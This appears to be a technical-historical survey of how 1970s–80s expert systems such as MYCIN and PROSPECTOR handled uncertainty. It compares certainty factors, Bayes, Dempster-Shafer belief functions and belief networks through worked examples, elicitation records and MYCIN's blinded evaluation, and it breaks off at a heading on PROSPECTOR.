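# Practical criteria for choosing how an AI system handles uncertainty: implementation, elicitation, explanation and computing cost

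## The methods on offer and the practical questions behind the choice

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a narrow field, such as the choice of antibiotics, by applying knowledge that its builders obtained from human specialists. Much of that knowledge is uncertain, since a symptom can point to a disease without proving it. The builders therefore need an uncertainty formalism, which is a method for representing degrees of belief and combining them as evidence comes in. Probability theory is the oldest such method and has the strongest theoretical case, but most builders in the 1970s and 1980s preferred a simplified version of it or a different, simpler scheme. They cared about how easy a method was to program, how readily experts could supply its numbers, whether users could follow its conclusions and how much computation it took. In choosing simpler methods, they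 risked losing soundness, which is the agreement of a method's conclusions with the laws of probability or another stated standard of rational belief.

### Rules and the people behind them

Much of the vocabulary comes from MYCIN, a program for advising physicians on meningitis and blood infections that a Stanford University group began developing in the early 1970s. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) set three aims for an expert system, only the first of which concerns the quality of its advice: solving complex problems at an expert's level, being understandable to people, and accommodating new knowledge easily.

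Such a system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about the subject, and the inference engine applies them to a case. A rule has the form "if A and B, then C". Rules can form chains, so "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" lead from the datum A to the conclusion C. MYCIN mostly works backward along the chain. It starts from a question, such as which organism is causing an infection, finds the rules relevant to it, and prompts the physician for the data those rules need.

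Writing the rules usually takes two people, an expert who knows the subject and a knowledge engineer who interviews the expert and encodes the answers. The people who later consult the system form a third group, in MYCIN's case practising physicians. The choice of uncertainty formalism affects all three, because the expert has to supply its numbers, the engineer has to program it, and the user has to make sense of its results.

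DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of organic molecules, used rules without degrees of belief. This approach did not suit medicine. Buchanan and Shortliffe recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, the physicians who supplied MYCIN's first rules, kept using phrases such as "suggests" or "lends credence to". In a later version of MYCIN with about 500 rules, all but roughly 60 had a number for the strength of the conclusion.

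An inference engine can stop searching once a rule without exceptions establishes a conclusion. If the rule is uncertain, every other rule on the same question remains relevant, and the engine needs a formula for combining them. It also needs a formula for carrying uncertainty through a chain of rules, and others for premises that join several propositions with "and" or "or". For someone building a system, a formalism is a set of these formulas and the numbers they take as input.

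### What full probability asks for

On the Bayesian view, a probability measures how strongly a person believes a proposition, given what they know, and the bets they would accept reveal it. The classic argument for obeying the laws of probability is that an opponent can offer anyone who breaks them a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Wise and Henrion (1986, reissued 2013), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, stress that such results prescribe how to reason rather than describe how people actually do.

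The difficulty with a full joint probability distribution, a complete account of someone's beliefs, is the number of probabilities it requires. For m propositions, each either true or false, it gives a probability to each of the 2^m possible combinations. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the last one follows from the others, which leaves 2^m − 1 to supply. Two propositions need 3 numbers, ten need 1,023, and thirty, still a small number for a medical program, need 1,073,741,823. An expert who gave one judgment a minute without pause would take 17 hours for ten propositions and about two thousand years for thirty. The program would then have to revise the whole distribution whenever new evidence arrived.

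Rules supply far too few numbers to fill the table. A rule with a strength attached amounts to one conditional probability, that of its conclusion given its premise, so it places a single constraint on the whole distribution. Wise and Henrion's small test case, a diagnosis of nuclear reactor accidents, has nine rules linking 18 propositions, for which a full table needs 262,143 numbers. Any method that draws conclusions from so few constraints must make assumptions about the rest of the distribution, above all about how strongly the propositions tend to be true together. Builders sometimes leave these assumptions implicit in the combining formula instead of stating them.

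### The methods and their formulas

Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* uses a story that makes the formulas easy to compare. Mr Holmes's neighbour Dr Watson phones to say that he hears a burglar alarm from the direction of Holmes's house. Watson is a practical joker, so Holmes calls another neighbour, Mrs Gibbons, who drinks now and then but is far more reliable. She has heard the alarm too. Holmes must decide how strongly to believe that the alarm has sounded and that there has been a burglary.

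**Simple Bayes.** Bayes' theorem turns the probability of a finding given a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the finding:

p(h | e) = p(e | h) × p(h) / p(e)

Here h is the hypothesis, e is the finding, and p(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the finding is known. Simple Bayes, also known as "naive" or "idiot" Bayes, extends the theorem to many findings. It assumes that exactly one of the hypotheses is true and that the findings are conditionally independent given each hypothesis, which means that if we already know which hypothesis is true, learning one finding doesn't change the probability of another. The program then multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the probability of every finding under it, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

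In Heckerman's example, Watson calls with probability 0.8 if the alarm has sounded and 0.4 if it has not. Mrs Gibbons calls with probability 0.4 if it has sounded and 0.04 if it has not. Suppose the prior for the alarm is 0.01, which is close to what the rest of Heckerman's numbers imply. If both call, the product is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.0032 for "alarm" and 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.0158 for "no alarm". Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.17 that the alarm sounded. With this method, one yes-or-no hypothesis with 29 findings needs 59 numbers, a prior and two per finding, while the full table for the same thirty propositions needs over a billion.

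**Odds and likelihood ratios.** The same calculation is shorter in odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its negation. The likelihood ratio λ of a finding is its probability if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Updating then takes one multiplication:

new odds = λ × old odds

Watson's call has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2, and Mrs Gibbons's has a ratio of 0.4/0.04 = 10. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by both ratios gives odds of 20 to 99, which is a probability of 0.17 again. PROSPECTOR, an adviser on mineral exploration built at SRI International in California, used such a scheme. Saffiotti's *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty* describes it as a way to cope with the shortage of data, because an expert can state a few likelihood ratios from experience. However, the stated ratios may be inconsistent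 with one another. PROSPECTOR also lets the expert specify separately what follows when a rule's premise is false, which other rule-based schemes settle by a fixed assumption.

**Certainty factors.** MYCIN's certainty factor is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how much a piece of evidence raises or lowers belief in a conclusion. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the combined factor is

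x + y(1 − x)

so that the second rule closes a fraction y of the gap that the first left between its own factor and certainty. Holmes's rule for Watson's call has a factor of 0.5 and the rule for Mrs Gibbons's call 0.9. Together they give 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. Along a chain the factors multiply. A further rule, "if alarm, then burglary", has a factor of 0.99, and 0.99 × 0.95 gives 0.94 for burglary.

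Two negative factors combine in the same way with the signs reversed. When one factor is positive and the other negative, later versions of MYCIN divide their sum by 1 minus the smaller absolute value, so 0.55 and −0.5 yield 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. For a premise with several parts, the program takes the smallest factor if the parts are joined by "and" and the largest if they are joined by "or". Heckerman's example is a rule that chest pain and shortness of breath indicate a heart attack with factor 0.9. If the evidence supports the two symptoms with factors of 0.7 and 0.9, the program multiplies the rule's factor by the smaller of these, giving the conclusion a factor of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

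The factor of 0.95 measures how much the evidence changes belief and is not a probability. Heckerman shows that a positive factor corresponds to a likelihood ratio λ through the formula (λ − 1)/λ. A ratio of 2 becomes 0.5, a ratio of 10 becomes 0.9, and their product, 20, becomes 0.95. The factor of 0.95 and the probability of 0.17 therefore describe the same evidence. The factor does not include the initial belief, so the expert does not have to supply a prior.

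**Fuzzy set methods** grade how well a vague term applies. A man 48 inches tall belongs to the set of tall men to degree 0, a man of 84 inches to degree 1, and men in between to some intermediate degree. This vagueness differs from uncertainty because it remains after someone has measured the man. Builders of expert systems nonetheless applied the same arithmetic to uncertain propositions. The grade of "A and B" is the minimum of the two grades, the grade of "A or B" is the maximum, and the grade of a rule's conclusion is its premise's grade multiplied by the rule's strength. If 0.5 and 0.9 are Holmes's grades for the two neighbours' reports, "both are right" gets 0.5 and "at least one is right" gets 0.9. The final rule gives its conclusion a grade of 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89. Probability theory would give 0.45 for "both" and 0.95 for "at least one" if the reports were independent. It gives the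 fuzzy answers only when the two propositions overlap as much as possible.

The theory of **belief functions**, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, lets evidence support a set of possibilities without dividing the support among its members. In Shafer's example, which Wise and Henrion retell, a man named Fred says that the streets are not icy. Fred speaks carefully and accurately 80 per cent of the time and otherwise says whatever comes to mind. His statement therefore gives 0.8 to "not icy", nothing to "icy", and 0.2 to the set of both possibilities, which expresses no opinion. A Bayesian could not answer without also knowing how likely ice was beforehand or how often Fred is right when he is careless.

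Dempster's rule combines two such assignments by multiplying each share of support in the first by each share in the second. Each product goes to the overlap between the sets that the two shares support. In Holmes's case, Watson's call puts 0.5 on "alarm" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted, while Mrs Gibbons's puts 0.9 on "alarm" and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. After combination, 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 stays uncommitted, so "alarm" gets 0.95. Certainty factors give the same result because, as Gordon and Shortliffe explain in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, the two formulas coincide whenever both pieces of evidence support the same hypothesis.

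Their medical example shows what the extra machinery is for. A patient has jaundice, and the possible causes are hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. One finding supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis" to degree 0.6. Another counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7, which means it supports the set of the other three. The theory assigns the product, 0.42, to cirrhosis, the only disease in both sets, although neither finding singled it out. It reports an interval for each hypothesis, from the support for it to 1 minus the support for its negation. After these two findings, the interval for hepatitis is 0 to 0.30.

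When the two sets have nothing in common, Dempster's rule discards their product and scales up the remaining products so that they total 1. If a third finding supports hepatitis to degree 0.8, the discarded products total 0.56, and dividing the rest by 0.44 leaves hepatitis with about 0.55. The number of sets grows quickly. Four causes have 16 subsets, counting the empty one. With m yes-or-no propositions, there are 2^m possibilities and 2^(2^m) subsets of them, which is over four billion subsets for five propositions.

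**Belief networks.** A belief network, or Bayesian network, is a graph with a node for each variable and arrows for direct influence. A missing arrow states a conditional independence. Each variable has a table with its probability for every combination of the variables that point to it. Heckerman's network for Holmes covers six propositions: burglary (b), an earthquake that might also set off the alarm (e), the alarm (a), a radio newscast about the earthquake (n), and the two calls (w and g). The joint distribution is the product of the tables:

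p(e, b, a, n, w, g) = p(e) × p(b) × p(a | e, b) × p(n | e) × p(w | a) × p(g | a)

The tables hold 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12 numbers, against 63 for the full distribution. Adding up the combinations in which both calls arrive gives burglary a probability of about 0.0016, up from 0.0001 before the calls. The odds have risen about sixteenfold, which Heckerman's conversion turns into a certainty factor of 0.94, the same figure that the chain of rules produced. The two methods agree here on the shift in belief, but they no longer agree once the earthquake is taken into account.

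The model needs few numbers only if the graph is sparse, meaning that each variable has few direct causes. A variable with k direct causes needs 2^k numbers, which is 4 for the alarm but 1,024 for a symptom with ten possible causes. The noisy-OR model, a further simplification, reduces this to about one number per cause. Heckerman adds that people find it much easier to judge whether one thing depends directly on another than to put a number on that dependence, so an expert can draw the graph first and fill in the tables afterwards.

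Early builders did not have belief networks in usable form. Several researchers had invented them independently, the first in 1921, but Jin Kim and Judea Pearl's efficient scheme for updating them dates from 1983. At first it worked only for graphs with a single path between any two nodes. Shortliffe, who had developed certainty factors, later came to support belief networks. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman present them as overcoming many of the older model's limitations.

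The maximum entropy principle fills in the missing numbers of a joint distribution by choosing, among all the distributions that fit the stated rules, the one that adds the least information. It is too slow for practical use with more than a few propositions and matters mainly as a standard for comparing the other methods, which is how Wise and Henrion treat it.

### The practical questions

Wise and Henrion divide the issues in choosing a method into theoretical ones, such as what kind of uncertainty the numbers stand for, practical ones, and the question of whether the choice alters the conclusions. Their practical questions are five:

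- How easy is the method to implement? A program with certainty factors can keep one running number per hypothesis and update it with a one-line formula. Dempster's rule has to keep track of sets.
- What knowledge structures does it imply? Certainty factors fit separate rules that run from evidence to conclusion. A belief network needs a graph of the whole problem.
- How easily can experts supply the judgments it needs? This covers the kind of judgment as well as the number. Citing Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Heckerman argues that physicians are more comfortable judging how likely a symptom is given a disease than the reverse, and certainty factors ask for the reverse.
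- How easily can people understand the conclusions? MYCIN's developers planned from the start for a program that could explain and justify its recommendations to physicians.
- How much computation does it take?

Wise and Henrion had the impression that these issues, "particularly the last", had been the main determinants of builders' choices up to that time. Both were well placed to observe this, but they favoured probability and offer no survey of builders. Buchanan and Shortliffe's account of MYCIN partly supports their view. It describes the motives behind certainty factors as "largely pragmatic", but also reports that some of the team preferred a single number per rule because a sounder scheme would have required two or more estimates from the experts. That reason concerns elicitation, the work of obtaining numbers from people, rather than machine time.

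Researchers often discuss the same division in terms from John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two founders of the logical approach to artificial intelligence. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), they call a representation epistemologically adequate if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts it actually has. A description of the world as particles and forces may be true, but it fails this test because nobody can use it to state that John is at home. They call a representation heuristically adequate if its language can express the reasoning steps that solve a problem, though they proposed this notion tentatively and did not develop it.

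McCarthy and Hayes accepted that a reasoning program would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events, but they objected to attaching a probability to every sentence. It was unclear how to do so for sentences containing "all" or "some" in a way that matched how strongly people believed them. The information needed to assign the numbers was also "not ordinarily available", so a formalism that required them was, in their terms, epistemologically inadequate.

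By the 1980s the meanings of epistemological and heuristic adequacy had changed. Henrion (1986), in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, uses epistemological adequacy to mean how well a method can represent the different aspects of reasoning with uncertainty, and heuristic adequacy to mean how easy the method is to use and how much computation it needs. By these definitions, the complaint about missing information is largely about heuristic adequacy, because it concerns the work of getting numbers and does not settle whether probability could represent the beliefs if someone supplied them.

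### Nine objections to probability

Henrion, who defends probability, collected the criticisms then current among researchers in artificial intelligence:

1. Probability requires vast amounts of data or an unreasonable number of expert judgments.
2. It cannot express ignorance, vagueness or uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.
3. It does not distinguish reasons for a conclusion from reasons against it, or identify the sources of uncertainty.
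4. Its inferences are hard to explain.
5. It cannot express the imprecision of language.
6. It requires unrealistic assumptions of independence.
7. It is computationally intractable.
8. It is not how people reason.
9. The choice of method makes little difference anyway.

Henrion points out that some of these complaints apply to particular simplified systems, not to probability itself. The complaint about independence is fair against simple Bayes, but a full joint distribution can represent any dependence. The complaint about data assumes that probabilities must come from counted frequencies, but Bayesians also accept an expert's judgment. Henrion replies to those who want reasons for and against kept apart that the logarithms of likelihood ratios add up, so each piece of evidence can be listed with its own contribution for or against. On a base-10 scale, Watson's call contributes 0.3 and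 Mrs Gibbons's contributes 1.0.

Henrion concedes that probabilists had mostly not addressed the imprecision of language, but doubts that fuzzy methods describe it any better. In a 1977 study by the psychologist Gregg Oden, multiplying the grades of two vague terms matched people's judgments of the combination more closely than taking the smaller grade did.

Henrion questions whether a program should copy human reasoning. For example, James tests positive for syphilis on a blood test with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. His physician puts the chance of disease at 99 per cent, but only about 1 in 10,000 men of his background has it, so the true figure is about 1 per cent. A program that copied the physician's reasoning would repeat the error. Henrion would instead judge a method by the quality of its results.

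The remaining objections have to be tested against evidence, which the following sections present. Mathematical analysis shows which independence assumptions each formula makes, and complexity results bear on the objection that a method is intractable. Experiments and field studies measure the burden of judgment on experts, and user studies test whether people can follow the explanations. Simulations and side-by-side comparisons test the claim that the choice of method makes little difference. That claim matters most to a builder, because if it is true, there is no reason to take on the extra work of a sounder method. In 1986 Henrion found that belief in the claim rested "primarily on ideology", with little systematic analysis or published experiment to support it.

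## What the builders of MYCIN and PROSPECTOR reported

The earliest evidence on choosing an uncertainty formalism comes from the people who built the systems. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the Stanford group's unusually full records, which include papers, a memo, a week of electronic mail, and evaluations of MYCIN's advice. The builders of PROSPECTOR faced a similar shortage of data but chose a different formalism. Accounts like these are good evidence of the builders' motives and fair evidence of whether a program worked in its own field. They are weak evidence that one formalism is better than another, because a team satisfied with its program has little reason to rebuild it with different formulas.

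### Why MYCIN's team left Bayes' theorem

MYCIN's builders first planned to give each rule a weight between 0 and 1, treat it as a probability, and combine the weights by Bayes' theorem, as most medical diagnosis programs then did. Shortliffe and Buchanan explained in a 1975 paper, *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine*, why they changed this plan.

One reason was the amount of data simple Bayes needs, which includes the probability of every finding under every hypothesis. MYCIN's rules linked evidence directly to 25 organisms, and a consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions. Even if only 50 yes-or-no findings bore on the diagnosis, simple Bayes would need 50 × 25 = 1,250 conditional probabilities and a prior for each organism, and it would still assume conditional independence. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, the builders say they could not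 acquire that many separate numbers.

The other reason was that experts objected to treating a rule's strength as a probability. In one of MYCIN's rules, finding that an organism is gram-positive, round and grows in chains is suggestive evidence, with strength 0.7, that it is a streptococcus. If 0.7 is a probability, the same findings give "not a streptococcus" a probability of 0.3. The expert accepted the 0.7 but rejected the 0.3, because the findings were in no way evidence against streptococcus. Shortliffe and Buchanan concluded that the number measured how strongly the evidence supported the hypothesis, and they designed the certainty factor so that evidence for a hypothesis adds no support to its negation.

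The refusal is not evidence against probability itself. If the expert meant 0.7 as an increase in belief, the findings made "not a streptococcus" less likely than before, and the expert was right to reject 0.3 as a measure of support for it. The refusal does show that an expert asked for the strength of a rule may answer a different question from the one the engineer had in mind.

The team also considered replacing numbers with verbal categories, so that several pieces of "weakly suggestive" evidence would add up to "moderately suggestive" evidence, and so on. But nobody could say how many weak pieces should make a moderate one, and conclusions would change abruptly whenever the count crossed a threshold. They preferred a continuous formula, in which small changes in the inputs had only small effects on the result.

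Patrick Suppes, a philosopher on Shortliffe's thesis committee, asked whether the model described how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the team answered that it did neither. They wanted a program that made decisions comparable to those of experts and that both experts and practising physicians could understand. Much of the later criticism is based on a standard of rational belief that the inventors of certainty factors did not set out to meet, although Suppes did persuade Shortliffe to relate the factors to probability theory.

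### What a single number had to cover

The engineers in effect asked MYCIN's experts how much more strongly they believed the conclusion once they knew the premises to be true, but the answers also included other judgements. A rule for burned patients suggests treating for the bacterium *Pseudomonas* and leaves out several other organisms that can infect burns. *Pseudomonas* infections are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics, so the rule's factor reflects the danger of missing the organism as well as its likelihood. Some factors also included doubt about the rule itself, so a factor of 0.2 could mean either that the evidence raised the probability by 20 per cent or that the expert believed in some positive association but was only 20 per cent sure of it.

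Decision theory separates probabilities from the good and bad consequences of acting on them. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's builders agree that this separation would have made good theoretical sense, but say it required more precision than infectious disease experts were willing or able to supply. By 1984 they thought certainty factors were more accurately described as measures of how important it is to act on a conclusion, and they described their original attempt to justify the factors with probability theory as flawed.

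Combining danger and likelihood in a single certainty factor made the experts' task easier but later maintenance harder. If a new drug made *Pseudomonas* easy to treat, someone would have to find and reset every factor that reflected its danger, with no record of how much danger had contributed to each number.

The MYCIN team knew of the theoretical problems early. In January 1976 Shortliffe, helped by medical student Dana Ludwig, wrote a long internal memo on the model's limitations. It covered several of the points that Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital published later that year. Shortliffe outlined five alternative models and argued for carefully considering one that used prior probabilities of the hypotheses as well as the factors on the rules.

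The team never implemented it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* says this was partly for lack of time, but more because MYCIN's decisions were proving excellent in spite of the theory and some members preferred to ask experts for one number per rule. The memo is the best evidence in the MYCIN record that the team deliberately traded soundness for convenience. However, the judgement that performance was excellent was still partly informal then. The first formal evaluation, which Shortliffe reported in 1974, had found that experts approved of just under 75 per cent of the program's advice, which the team thought too low for a truly expert program.

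### Engineering decisions

Several features of MYCIN that later critics examined were programming decisions rather than parts of the certainty factor model. The best known is a threshold that makes MYCIN treat a proposition as unknown unless its certainty factor exceeds 0.2. For a rule of the form "if A and B and C, then D", the program first tries to establish A, and if A's certainty factor does not exceed 0.2, it drops the rule without asking about B or C. The factor of a joint premise is the smallest of its parts' factors, so the rule could have contributed very little anyway. The threshold shortened consultations by avoiding chains of reasoning that could hardly affect the result. Jerry Wallis later extended the idea to whole chains. If three successive rules have factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, the final conclusion has a factor of only 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196 even when the first premise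 is certain, so a program with this threshold can skip the questions that lead into the chain.

The builders call the 0.2 threshold arbitrary. It had to be high enough to save work and to keep MYCIN from treating for nearly everything, since a very sick patient shows a little evidence of almost every disease. It also had to be low enough to retain important possibilities. The threshold was meant to save questions, but it also influenced which numbers the experts supplied and what those numbers meant. Rule writers sometimes chose factors knowing that two rules with factors of 0.1 combine to 0.19, which is too little to put an organism on the list. The factors in MYCIN's rules cluster around 0.8 and 0.2, and the builders explain the lower cluster as the smallest factor that would let a conclusion count.

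MYCIN's builders also changed the formula for conflicting evidence for practical reasons. The original version kept two running totals for each hypothesis, one for belief and one for disbelief, and subtracted the second from the first at the end. Eight or nine supporting rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 bring the first total to about 0.999. If a single rule with a factor of 0.8 then counts against the hypothesis, the result is 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199, just under the threshold. One contrary finding could therefore cancel any number of favourable ones, and this sometimes led MYCIN to wrong conclusions.

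Bill van Melle's revision, in use from about 1977, added the division by 1 minus the smaller value, so the same evidence gives 0.199/0.2, or about 0.99. The revision also saved storage, because the program needed to keep only one number. Under the old scheme it had to keep both totals, or the result would have depended on the order in which the rules succeeded. The program stored factors as whole numbers from 0 to 1000 because decimal arithmetic was slower in Interlisp, the version of the Lisp programming language the team used to write MYCIN.

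Another weakness is that certainty factors approach 1 very quickly when many rules agree. Five rules with a factor of 0.3 give 0.83, and ten give 0.97. A hypothesis supported by ten rules with a factor of 0.5 reaches 0.999, and one supported by twenty comes so close to 1 that the program could barely tell the two hypotheses apart. The equivalent likelihood ratios, as in PROSPECTOR, would still differ clearly, at about a thousand and about a million. MYCIN's builders noted that damping factors could have fixed the problem, but they didn't devise any because it was never serious for infections.

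The other weakness was that MYCIN's rule format did not allow a premise of the form "A or B or C", so rule writers had to write three separate rules. If each rule has a certainty factor of 0.5 and all three premises hold, the combined factor is 0.875, although an expert who considers A, B and C interchangeable signs of the same thing might have given the whole premise 0.5. Allowing "or" premises would have been easy, but the builders reported no clear need for it. They judged each flaw by whether it led to bad advice in the cases they ran.

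### Setting the numbers in practice

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* prints in full the emails from February and March 1976, which show that elicitation was less tidy. Victor Yu, a physician, was writing the rules for meningitis. Much of the evidence was clinical and weak, so Yu used factors of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 and relied on the combining formula to add them up.

William Clancey, then a student on the project, and Buchanan objected that these numbers were too precise. Clancey had found that certainty factors above 0.2 could shift by as much as 0.2 without changing which rules succeeded. Below the 0.2 threshold, small differences determined whether a conclusion counted, and nobody had a firm sense of how 0.05 differed from 0.1. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without damaging Yu's system. Aikins also reported a Stanford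 specialist's view that East Coast experts would probably not agree with Stanford's factors.

Yu replied that rules were easy to add to MYCIN but hard to justify. With a stated scale and reference points, the doctor in Boston could at least see what a number was supposed to mean, and if that doctor disagreed and had data, the team needed to know. Yu answered the complaint that this work took time away from adding medical knowledge by citing Matthew 7:24–27, the parable of the houses built on rock and on sand.

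Clancey then tried to work out what it takes for a rule to be modular, meaning that it may be applied whatever else is known and however its premise was established. The test case was whether to carry an umbrella:

- If the forecast gives a 20 per cent chance of rain, expect rain (0.1).
- If it is summer, expect rain (−0.9).
- If there are many clouds, expect rain (0.1).

Clancey thought each rule reasonable by itself. But when all three premises held, the formula then in use gave −0.71, while Clancey's own judgment was 0.5. The revised formula gives −0.88, which is even further from that judgment. Clouds and a forecast of this kind are both unusual in summer, so they deserve far more weight then. Clancey's remedy was to write further rules for the combinations of findings. This works for three findings, which have seven combinations, but ten have 1,023, as many as the numbers in the full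 joint distribution that the builders had set out to avoid.

MYCIN's designers also deliberately violated the model's independence assumptions. A high fever and a high white cell count both indicate how severe an infection is, and the knowledge base used both so that the program could still reach a conclusion if one was missing. When both were present, the program counted the shared information twice. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes how the builders tried to limit this double counting. They grouped dependent findings into one rule where they could, checked new rules for overlap with old ones, and set the factors on overlapping rules as a compromise between the case where all the evidence is present and the case where most of it is missing. They call this solution pragmatic and "not entirely satisfactory".

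Part of the work that a sounder formalism would have required at the start was therefore done later, by editing rules. The reports do not give the hours spent on this editing, so they cannot show whether certainty factors saved the experts time overall. But they show that any saving was smaller than the need for only one number per rule suggests.

### How much the numbers mattered

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper measured how much MYCIN's conclusions depended on the exact factors in its rules. They ran ten meningitis cases repeatedly, each time rounding all the factors to a coarser scale but keeping the combining formula the same. With five intervals, for example, they rounded factors to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and treated negative factors the same way. They then compared the list of likely organisms and the recommended drugs with those from the original factors.

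| Intervals in the scale | Largest possible change to a factor | Same organisms and therapy | Different organisms, same therapy | Different therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 9 cases | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

In the bottom row, the scale has only the values 0, 0.5 and 1. MYCIN's two most common factors, 0.2 and 0.8, are rounded to 0 and 1, so the weak rules have no effect and the strong rules are treated as certain. The organism list changed in nine of the ten cases, but the therapy changed in only three.

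*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* attributes this stability to the structure of the problem. MYCIN's chains of rules are short, so rounding errors don't build up much. For all but a few key questions, a single rule often settles the conclusion, so the combining formula has little effect. One drug also acts against many organisms, so a wrong list of organisms can still lead to the right prescription. These explanations are specific to MYCIN and infectious disease, and a program with long chains, or one that had to name a single cause, would lack this protection.

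The builders concluded that certainty factors could shift by 0.2 in either direction without much effect. The data support this for therapy but not quite for diagnosis, because the scale with three intervals moved no factor by more than 0.17 and still changed the organism list in half the cases. The smaller differences between scales mean little with only ten cases, as the better result for four intervals than for five suggests.

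The finding made elicitation easier by persuading rule writers that they need not agonise over whether to choose 0.7 or 0.8. The builders came to think that four or five degrees of strength were enough for their experts. In *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the book, they add that the details of the factors mattered less than the content and structure of the rules.

Clancey and Cooper varied the inputs but not the method, so their experiment supports a narrower claim than the objection that the choice of formalism makes little difference. Rounding moves some factors up and others down, so many of the errors may cancel. A formula that consistently counts shared evidence twice errs in one direction, so its errors would not cancel in this way.

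### The blinded evaluation

MYCIN's evaluators disagreed so often that the team needed three attempts to find out how good the program was. In the 1974 study, five Stanford specialists reviewed its advice on 15 patients with blood infections. In the next, the team paid a small honorarium to ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford, and some took more than a year to return their forms. Approval was about 75 per cent in both studies, but nobody knew how a human expert would have scored. The reviewers also knew they were judging a computer, and one complained that it lacked an adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

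Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) corrected both faults in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial infection. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow in the same division, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. With the treatment the patient had actually received, this made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the treatment of meningitis, rated each prescription without knowing who had written it or that one of the ten came from a program.

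| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases approved by a majority, at least five of the eight evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
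| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest rating, and the differences among the ten prescribers as a group were statistically significant. But MYCIN was only two ratings out of 80 ahead of the first faculty member, so the test does not establish that it was better than the best specialists. The treatment actually given matched MYCIN on the other two measures, but the hospital's physicians had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

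*The Problem of Evaluation* reports a further analysis of the data by Reed Letsinger, a graduate student. On average, two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 per cent of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than six of the eight evaluators agreed on whether to approve or reject. Some evaluators gave different ratings to identical treatments of the same patient. When Letsinger scored the evaluators' own recommendations by their colleagues' votes, they averaged 70 per cent, slightly above MYCIN. The chapter also gives a figure of 70 to 80 per cent at best for Stanford's faculty, which does not match the published table.

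The experts' disagreement matters more than the ranking when choosing a formalism. When experts differ on four judgments in ten, a study with ten cases can distinguish a specialist from a medical student, but it would probably miss a modest difference between two ways of combining evidence. Such a study also tests the whole program at once. Yu and colleagues attribute MYCIN's success to its detailed and up-to-date knowledge base, its systematic search for rare diseases and the clinical judgment behind its rules, and do not mention the certainty factor formula.

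Buchanan and Shortliffe's working hypothesis was that their design choices were sufficient for good performance. They write in *Major Lessons from This Work* that "sufficiency is a weak claim", and they did not claim that any choice was necessary or beyond improvement. They thought certainty factors were precise enough for identifying a group of likely hypotheses, but had doubts about using them to pick the single best one. MYCIN needed only the group, because physicians treat a severe infection before they know its cause and choose drugs that cover the likely and the dangerous causes.

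The MYCIN team did not run the same medical knowledge under another formalism, so it could not show that certainty factors were the better choice. It never built the model from Shortliffe's memo, and Gordon and Shortliffe studied the Dempster-Shafer theory but did not put it into the program. A sounder formalism might have made MYCIN perform better or worse, or made no difference.

MYCIN gave good advice but still did not come into use. The group stopped developing the infectious disease knowledge base in 1978 and never ran its planned trial on hospital wards. The reasons it gave were the price of computers that could run Interlisp, gaps in the program's medical knowledge and a user interface that made busy physicians type answers to dozens of questions; it did not cite the uncertainty formalism.

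### PROSPECTOR's two numbers per rule

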